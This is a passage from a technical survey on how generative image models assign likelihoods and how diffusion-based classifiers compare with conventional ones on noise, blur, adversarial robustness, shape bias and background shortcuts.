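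Kirichenko and colleagues also reduced the capacity of the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, which made it harder for them to copy such local patterns. The flow then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. Flows could also separate two collections when the researchers trained them explicitly to do so. Flows can therefore avoid the anomaly, but ordinary likelihood training does little to make them learn what a picture shows.

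Another explanation is that a region can have a high density but little volume. The probability that a model generates a picture from a region is the density there multiplied by the region's volume. For example, the density of the random latent codes described earlier is highest at zero, but almost all codes lie far from zero because there is much more space farther out. Similarly, house numbers could have a very high density but fill so little space that a model trained on CIFAR-10 almost never generates one.

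Guth and colleagues found evidence of this trade-off in small greyscale versions of ImageNet pictures. The densities of the test pictures differed by a factor of up to about $10^{14{,}000}$. If high-density and low-density regions had similar volumes, low-density pictures would never appear in a collection of 50,000. The low-density regions must therefore be larger by nearly the same factor.

The researchers also estimated in how many directions a picture can vary locally. They considered a picture $x$ with added noise of variance $t$, and the best possible reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the noisy version:

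$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 .$$

In a picture of a blank wall, nearly all the noise is easy to identify and remove, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ is small. In a picture of gravel, much of the noise could be real detail, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ can approach the full number of pixels, here 4,096. Pictures with high densities had a lower $d_{\text{eff}}$, which fits the idea that they fill less space.

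The geometric account explains how a picture can have a high density and still be rare. It does not explain why particular unfamiliar pictures, such as house numbers, have high densities, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out about an earlier version of the account. Prediction from neighbouring pixels does explain this, so the two accounts are compatible.

### A ranking from simple to complex

The same pattern appears within a single collection. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10's test pictures by density under several models, including networks such as DINOv2 that were not designed to give a density. For those networks, they calculated how strongly the network stretches the space around each picture, a quantity similar to the second term in the flow formula.

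The models generally ranked smooth pictures with large plain areas at the top and cluttered, textured ones at the bottom. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 between a diffusion model and PixelCNN++. The correlation with simplicity, measured by JPEG file size, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for the diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels one by one.

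DINOv2 was an exception on CIFAR-10, where its ranking had almost no correlation with those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT. On ImageNet pictures, its ranking agreed with those of other models. Lu and colleagues suspect that DINOv2's CIFAR-10 ranking was disrupted by enlarging the tiny pictures to the size the model requires.

To find out whether the ranking comes from the training pictures, they retrained three models on the 10% of pictures with the lowest density, and then on only the lowest-density picture. The table gives the rank correlation with a model trained on all the pictures. Entries with two numbers give results from two points during training.

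| Training pictures | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-density 10% | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| One picture | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| None | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

After training on one cluttered picture, iGPT and Glow still gave simple pictures the highest densities. PixelCNN++ seemed to rank pictures by how closely their colours and textures resembled the training picture. Glow's design partly produces the ranking by simplicity before any training, while iGPT and PixelCNN++ acquire it through training.

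Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 pictures and found that both gave nearly the same density to every picture. They take this as evidence that the estimates do not depend on which pictures were in the training set. The experiments by Lu and colleagues show that such agreement is not enough, because models can also agree when one of them was trained on only a single unrepresentative picture. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that their two networks could share a bias.

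*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same pattern in rectified flows, a newer type of generative model that, like diffusion models, turns noise into images along a continuous path.

### Which pictures have the highest density

In Guth and colleagues' model, the images with the highest probability density showed small objects on blank, often white backgrounds, while those with the lowest were filled with texture. Making an image brighter or darker hardly affected its density, but increasing its contrast lowered it.

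In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards even higher densities during image generation. Depending on when the steering began, the results were blurry pictures or cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. In a test on CIFAR-10, the steered pictures had higher densities than all 512 ordinary samples generated from the same starting point.

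They also blurred 192 photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it further. Across the blurred and unblurred pictures together, likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, measured by PNG file size. Blurring changes both quantities, and most of these pictures were blurred, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

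A picture's likelihood can therefore rise even as the picture becomes less similar to anything in the training set. If an experimenter blurs a photograph of an otter until the animal is unrecognisable, a higher likelihood is no reason to think that the picture still shows an otter.

### Accuracy and likelihood on the same pictures

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured both quantities on the same altered pictures. They trained a ResNet and a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, then added a random whole number from -8 to 8 to every pixel value in the test pictures, on a scale of 0 to 255.

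The noise lowered the ResNet's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%, but it changed likelihood far more. The number of pictures above 4.5 bits per dimension rose from 175 to 9,874 out of 10,000. So noise that rarely changed the classifier's label gave nearly every picture an extremely low likelihood under the generative model. This agrees with *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), which found low likelihoods for noise-like synthetic pictures under a model trained on ImageNet.

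Song and colleagues also searched for the most damaging changes of the same maximum size. An attack that takes many small steps reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 0% and also lowered the images' likelihoods. Two attacks that look for especially small changes reduced accuracy to 0% and 6%, but their images were harder to distinguish from clean ones by likelihood than images with random noise were. So the size of the drop in likelihood is a poor guide to how much a change harms the classifier.

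Since the damaging changes lowered likelihood, the researchers tried to undo them by raising it again. Their method, PixelDefend, replaces each value in the picture in turn with the most probable one within 16 steps. It raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 0% to 46%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92% to 85%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a later attack, designed for PixelDefend, that reduced accuracy to 9% with changes of up to about 8 steps, so raising a picture's likelihood does not reliably restore the right answer.

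### Likelihood and the visibility of noise

Likelihood predicts some aspects of human vision better than it predicts a classifier's mistakes. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky can be almost invisible in gravel. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2021), in *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances*, connect this with image likelihood. They use perceptual distances, formulas or networks that estimate how different two pictures look to people. For a small change from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, sensitivity is the perceptual distance $D_p$ divided by the size of the change in pixel values, and they propose that it follows

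$$\frac{D_p(x,\tilde{x})}{\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_2} \propto p(x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

In other words, the same change should be more noticeable in a likelier picture.

In *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023), Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues tested whether a picture's likelihood predicts how sensitive perceptual distances are to changes in it. They added noise with an L2 norm of about 1 to each of about 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, ten times per picture, and calculated likelihoods with PixelCNN++. For four of the five perceptual distances, sensitivity generally rose with likelihood, while the fifth was most sensitive for pictures of medium likelihood. A simple formula based on two factors related to probability had a correlation of 0.77 with the sensitivities.

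The likelihood of the noisy picture was usually a better predictor than the likelihood of the original. The worked example suggests why likelihood and visibility are connected. In a smooth area, both the model and a person can predict each point, so a small deviation stands out. The perceptual distances only approximate human judgement, and this experiment did not test whether classifiers also change their labels more often on likelier pictures.

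### Comparing the two measures

The next table compares how accuracy and likelihood respond to six kinds of change. "Same images" means one study measured both on the same pictures. "Separate studies" means the comparison is an inference from results for different pictures and models. "Unknown" means none of the studies discussed measured the effect, though others may have.

| Change | Accuracy | Image likelihood |
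|---|---|---|
| Random shift of up to 24 pixels | 76.0% → 73.2% (separate studies) | Unknown |
| Random noise of up to 8 steps | 92.0% → 87.3% (same images) | Falls sharply (same images) |
| Out-of-focus blur | Falls by 8.3 points for CLIP (separate studies) | Rises (separate studies) |
| Background from a random class | 96.2% → 76.3% (separate studies) | Unknown |
| Random latent move | 95% → 90.5% (separate studies) | Unknown |
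| Worst-case change of up to 8 steps | 92% → 0% (same images) | Falls (same images) |

The way models predict pixels gives some idea of what to expect in the unknown cells. A one-pixel crop shift leaves most pixels with the same neighbours, so likelihood should usually change little. A cyclic shift also creates a seam where opposite edges meet. A sideways shift of a CIFAR-10 image puts only 96 of its 3,072 values just after the seam.

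A new background could raise or lower an image's likelihood. For a picture of an otter in calm water, replacing the water with a busy street should lower the likelihood, while replacing it with a blank wall should raise it. Yet plain backgrounds lowered classifiers' accuracy by 12 to 16 points in experiments by Bersch and colleagues. For changes made in latent space, a likely move need not produce a likely picture.

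Accuracy and likelihood both fall when a change adds detail that is hard to predict and that also disrupts the classifier, as noise and worst-case changes do. When a change removes detail that the classifier uses, as blur does, accuracy falls but likelihood rises. Even when both fall, the drop in accuracy can vary greatly. Random noise and worst-case changes both lower likelihood, but random noise lowered the ResNet's accuracy by about 5 points, while worst-case changes lowered it by all 92.

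### Why neither measure identifies the object

Image likelihood, $p(x)$, cannot show what a classifier relies on, because an image has the same likelihood whichever classifier labels it.

Song and colleagues gave an example of two classifiers that treat the same pictures, with the same likelihoods, differently. They modified their ResNet to answer at random whenever a picture exceeded 4.5 bits per dimension. They calculated that the modified version's accuracy would be 90.6% on clean pictures, close to the original's 92.0%, but only 11.0% on the noisy ones, where the original scored 87.3%.

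A high likelihood also does not show that the generative model has recognised an object, since Nalisnick and colleagues' flow model gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single flat colour. With an autoregressive model, one could add up the log-likelihood terms for the otter's pixels and the background's pixels separately to see which region is easier to predict. But the otter's fur could be hard to predict and still be the best evidence for the label.

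A classifier that still gives the correct answer after noise or blur over the whole picture could be relying on either the animal or the river. Measuring likelihood as well does not help to determine which, because likelihood mainly reflects how smooth the altered picture is. A generative model can provide evidence about the label only if one compares the likelihood of the same picture under different labels.

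## Classifiers built from likelihoods

A generative classifier picks the label that makes an image most likely, so its model must account for the whole image. Researchers have hoped that this would make it rely more on the object and less on shortcuts, which are features, such as a typical background, that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. Generative classifiers classify by shape about as often as people do, and some resist misleading backgrounds far better than conventional networks trained on the same images. But one built from Stable Diffusion lost more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the backgrounds changed.

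### Detail that cancels

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of label $y$ for picture $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)} .$$

The denominator is the image likelihood. It is the same for every label, so it can't affect which label wins, and the tendency of generative models to favour simple pictures drops out with it. Taking logarithms gives the decision rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)\big].$$

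Any detail that is equally likely under every label also cancels. This example uses invented log-likelihoods for an image of an otter on a sofa.

| Part of the picture | "Otter" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise and other fine detail | −9,000 | −9,000 |
| Shape of the animal | −20 | −26 |
| Sofa | −12 | −8 |
| Total | −9,032 | −9,034 |

If both classes are equally common, "otter" scores 2 nats higher than the alternative, which gives it a probability of 88%. The fine detail makes up almost the whole score but has no effect on the answer. The sofa does affect it, because sofas are more common in pictures of cats. Bayes' theorem therefore removes detail unrelated to the label but keeps context such as the sofa.

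A generative model with exact likelihoods would give the same probabilities as a conventional classifier that had learned $p(y \mid x)$ exactly. If the two rely on different features in practice, the difference must come from how each falls short of this ideal.

A small error can change the predicted class. If the model misjudged the fine detail by 0.1% under one label only, the score would change by 9 nats and the classifier could choose "cat". Training does little to prevent such errors, because the label barely affects the training objective. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10 that was only 56.8% accurate as a classifier. Adding a classification objective and reserving part of the code for the class raised accuracy to 84.0% but made the likelihoods slightly worse. Zimmermann,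 Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, reached 95.0% with a model related to diffusion models, close to the 95.4% of a conventional network, and its likelihoods were better than the flow's.

### From predicted noise to a label

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, turned text-to-image diffusion models into classifiers without further training. The first of these methods works as follows:

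1. Write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of an otter".
2. Choose a noise level $t$, draw a noise pattern $\epsilon$, and mix it with the picture: $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises.
3. Give the noisy picture to the diffusion model with each prompt in turn, and have the model predict the noise.
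4. Measure the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.
5. Repeat with other noise levels and patterns, and choose the prompt with the lowest average error:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_i}, y)\rVert_2^2 .$$

A prompt that fits the picture helps the model separate the content from the noise. With suitable weights for each noise level, the model's average error in predicting the noise gives a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$, which the method uses in place of the likelihood. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in a compressed version of the picture instead of in its pixels.

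The error depends much more on the noise pattern than on the prompt, so Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues use the same patterns for every prompt. Most of this variation then cancels, as the fine detail does in the example.

The method only loosely calculates a likelihood, because it weights all noise levels equally and the likelihood bound does not. For a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, accuracy was 79.1% with equal weights and 74.0% with the bound's weights. The method is also slow, taking about 1,000 seconds to classify one picture with Stable Diffusion and 1,000 classes.

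### Resistance to worst-case changes

If an attacker alters a picture of a cat until a classifier labels it "dog", a good generative model of dog pictures should still assign it a low likelihood. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested this idea by using generative classifiers based on variational autoencoders to recognise handwritten digits and to tell aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10.

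The attacks on aeroplane and frog pictures started from images that every model classified correctly. After one of the stronger attacks, which changed each pixel value by up to 0.1 (about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale), the four generative designs still classified 22% to 66% of these images correctly. They were generally more resistant than the conventional networks in the study.

The researchers also rejected pictures with an unusually low likelihood under the predicted label, using a threshold that would reject 5% of clean training pictures. This test detected successful attacks on digits once the changes reached 0.3. On aeroplanes and frogs, it missed successful attacks with changes of 0.1, although people could see those changes.

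The results did not extend to harder tasks. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used only two CIFAR-10 classes, partly because their fully generative classifiers were less than 50% accurate on the full ten-class task. Zimmermann and colleagues built a much more accurate classifier, but it misclassified all 216 test images when they attacked it with changes of up to 8/255.

Fetaya and colleagues tested how digits and photographs differ by blending pairs of pictures. Their model gave blended digits a low likelihood, as it should, but gave blended CIFAR-10 pictures a slightly higher likelihood than the originals. An attack that searches between two pictures could therefore pass from one class to another undetected. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture tested and on none of the digits. When the researchers put digits on photographic backgrounds, a classifier still reached 98% accuracy, but blended pictures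 again had high likelihoods. This showed that the variety of the backgrounds caused the problem, rather than the difficulty of telling the classes apart.

That problem cannot fully explain the vulnerability, because the classifier that Zimmermann and colleagues attacked gave blended pictures low likelihoods and still failed every time.

### Shape and human-like mistakes

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested three text-to-image models on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had used to compare networks with people. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, and Parti is autoregressive. Shape bias is measured on one of these sets, in which each picture has conflicting shape and texture. The last column gives $\kappa$, which measures how closely a model's mistakes match people's, corrected for chance.

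| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy over 17 sets | Match with human errors ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

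All three generative classifiers came close to people's average shape bias of 96%. Only Imagen's errors were notably human-like, and people still agreed with one another much more than with any model. The generative classifiers used one prompt per class, so CLIP's 80% is a fairer comparison for shape bias than its 57%.

Some of the preference for shape may come from noise, which hides fine texture before it hides outlines. When Jaini and colleagues added diffusion-style noise to the images used to train and test a ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, though its accuracy over the 17 sets fell from 56% to 43%. A conventional classifier can therefore acquire much of this preference without modelling the image. But Parti does not work by removing noise and still had a shape bias of 92%, so noise cannot fully explain the preference. The three models also differ from ResNet-50 in size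 and training data, which may contribute.

### Shortcuts in the training data

The strongest evidence for generative classifiers comes from *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025). It compares generative and conventional classifiers trained on the same labelled data, which removes the difference in data that complicates the shape results. In Waterbirds, one of its five benchmarks, classifiers must tell water birds from land birds, and most training pictures show water birds over water and land birds over land. The hard test cases break patterns like this. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test cases, then on hard ones.

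| Benchmark | Possible shortcut | Conventional | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water or land behind the bird | 88.8% → 32.2% | 96.8% → 79.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Sex of the person | 92.4% → 50.5% | 91.2% → 69.4% |
| Camelyon, tissue slides | How a hospital prepares its slides | 95.2% → 78.3% | 98.3% → 90.8% |
| FMoW, satellite pictures | Features specific to a region or period | 51.1% → 27.5% | 62.8% → 35.8% |
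| CivilComments, text | Social groups that a comment mentions | 90.6% → 53.3% | 79.8% → 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on the hard cases in all five benchmarks, although their training did not specify which shortcuts to avoid. Some of their gains over better conventional methods were small. On CelebA, a conventional classifier retrained with balanced classes reached 68.9%.

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to the training signal that remains after a model has learned a shortcut. Once a conventional classifier can label most training birds confidently from the water, its error on those pictures is close to zero, so training on them no longer makes it learn about the bird. A generative model still has to predict what the bird looks like. Measurements on CivilComments are consistent with this explanation. The training signal from comments that matched the shortcut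 quickly faded in the conventional model but stayed strong in the generative one.

They also tested other explanations for the generative classifiers' advantage. Training a text classifier to predict the comments as well as their labels did not help, and neither did using larger conventional networks for images. A third test concerned the image models' compression network, which other researchers had trained on additional pictures. Replacing it with a simple method fitted only to the benchmark raised accuracy on Camelyon's hard cases but lowered it on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. That was still far above the conventional classifier's 32.2%, but the generative classifier had lost more than a third of its lead.

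A small mathematical model shows when the advantage should appear. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and contains a true feature, a misleading feature and many irrelevant numbers. The true feature is normally distributed around $y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The misleading feature equals $yB$ in 90% of cases and $-yB$ in the rest. A simple generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, fits a normal distribution to each class. With unlimited data, it weights each of these two features by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance within a class:

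$$w_{\text{true}} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_{\text{misleading}} = \frac{1.6\,B}{0.36\,B^2} .$$

For $B = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, these weights are 89 and 4.4, so the misleading feature has almost no influence. For $\sigma = 0.6$, the first weight falls to 5.6, and the classifier is right only 63% of the time when the two features disagree. In simulations with limited data, Li, Kumar and Pathak likewise found that the generative method relied far less on the misleading feature than a conventional method did when $\sigma$ was 0.15, but performed worse when $\sigma$ was 0.6.

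This generative classifier gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, wherever they are in the picture. If otters appeared in many poses but always in the same kind of river, the river could vary less than the otters and so get more weight.

### When the background changes

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a Stable Diffusion 2 classifier with OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder. The pictures came from ImageNet-B, introduced in *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024), which was made by outlining objects in photographs and using a diffusion model to paint new backgrounds around them. Fathi and colleagues used 525 pictures for each condition and also removed the backgrounds.

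| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Repainted from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Repainted from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Fathi and colleagues summarise the effect of colour and texture as a drop of 15 to 19 points for Stable Diffusion and about 2 points for OpenCLIP. Their table gives drops of 5.5 and 7.4 points for OpenCLIP, so the classifiers do differ, but by less than the summary suggests.

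The comparison also depends on the measure. With altered textures, the ratio of right to wrong answers fell from 10.7 to 2.6 for Stable Diffusion and from 39 to 9.1 for OpenCLIP, a factor of about four in both cases. Stable Diffusion's larger drop in percentage points may therefore be partly due to its lower starting accuracy. Removing the background separates the two models more clearly, with the ratio falling by a factor of 2.5 for Stable Diffusion and 1.2 for OpenCLIP.

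The test has only 20 classes, chosen for image quality, so its accuracies are not comparable with those from background swaps that used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The choice of pictures may also favour conventional classifiers, because Malik and colleagues started from photographs that a group of conventional networks usually classified correctly. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because its photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that a diffusion classifier reached 30.2% accuracy on that collection, compared with at most 20.8% for the conventional networks they tested, but they found no comparable advantage on two other collections.

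### Why large regions can dominate

A diffusion classifier adds up its errors over the whole image, so a small difference in error between two prompts can decide the label if it covers a large area. Suppose an otter fills 25 of 100 equal squares and a sofa fills the other 75. The error for the prompt "otter" is 4 units lower than for "cat" in each otter square and 1.5 units higher in each sofa square. In total, the error for "otter" is 100 units lower on the otter but 112.5 units higher on the sofa, so the classifier labels the image "cat".

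Adding up evidence over the picture is valid in itself, because the log-likelihood of a picture is also a sum. But an exact model would not count the same evidence repeatedly. Once part of the sofa has shown that there is a sofa, the rest of it adds little evidence about whether the animal is a cat. An approximate model with altered weights for the noise levels might count that evidence repeatedly.

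Fathi and colleagues support this explanation with maps of the errors, which were larger in the background than on the object at every noise level they measured. These maps are weak evidence by themselves because only differences in error between prompts affect the label. If the background is hard to predict under every prompt, its large errors cancel when the prompts are compared.

Their test of object size is more direct. Each picture contained two to five objects, one noticeably larger than the rest, and the classifier had to choose between a correct caption and one that named a wrong object. When the wrong caption misnamed the largest object, Stable Diffusion was right 95.3% of the time. When it misnamed a smaller one, accuracy fell to 58.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 76.8%. In the second case, both captions described the largest object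 correctly, so its contribution should have cancelled. But changing a word elsewhere in the caption probably also changes the predictions for the large object slightly, and these changes add up over its area.

But area cannot be the only factor. In the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the texture usually covers more area, yet Stable Diffusion mostly classified them by shape.

### Do the results conflict?

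The generative classifiers in the two background studies lost similar amounts of accuracy. The one trained on Waterbirds lost 17 points between ordinary and hard cases, and Stable Diffusion lost 19 when textures changed. The conventional classifiers differed much more, with the Waterbirds network losing 57 points and OpenCLIP losing 7. The two tests are too different for a precise comparison, but much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their different baselines.

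The Waterbirds network learned from a small dataset in which the background nearly always predicted the label. OpenCLIP's far larger training set shows many objects in many settings. Generative training may therefore help most when the training data contain a strong shortcut, and less when they include many examples where the shortcut fails.

An object on a blank background may be hard for Stable Diffusion to classify partly because the picture is unlike its training data, and not only because the context is missing. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that only 3.4% of ImageNet's test pictures would have passed the filters used to select Stable Diffusion 2's training data. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, found that diffusion classifiers did well on pictures that the same model had generated and much worse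 on pictures from other diffusion models.

The scoring rule also affects accuracy. Jaini and colleagues gave different noise levels different weights, while Fathi and colleagues weighted them equally. Jeong and colleagues found that adjusting these weights on 5% of a dataset could recover much of the accuracy that Stable Diffusion 3 lost on real pictures. Some of the reliance on backgrounds could therefore come from the scoring rule rather than the generative model. When Fathi and colleagues repeated part of their test with Stable Diffusion 3, altered textures lowered accuracy from 42.1% to 26.7%, but the low starting accuracy makes this a poor check on the size of the effect.

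### What a likelihood-based decision secures

A classifier built from likelihoods compares how likely an image is under each label. Features that are equally likely under every label cancel out, to the extent that the model estimates them equally well each time. Because the model is trained on the whole image, it also keeps learning about the object after a shortcut has begun to predict the label. These properties don't make the classifier ignore the background, since a river is evidence for an otter, and they don't protect it from worst-case changes to the image.

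Reliance on context is easier to examine in a diffusion classifier because its score is a sum over the image. With a mask of the otter, an experimenter can add up the score differences between two prompts separately for the animal and the water, and see which region determined the label. This requires no change to the picture, but the split is imperfect because the model also uses the surroundings to predict the noise on the otter.
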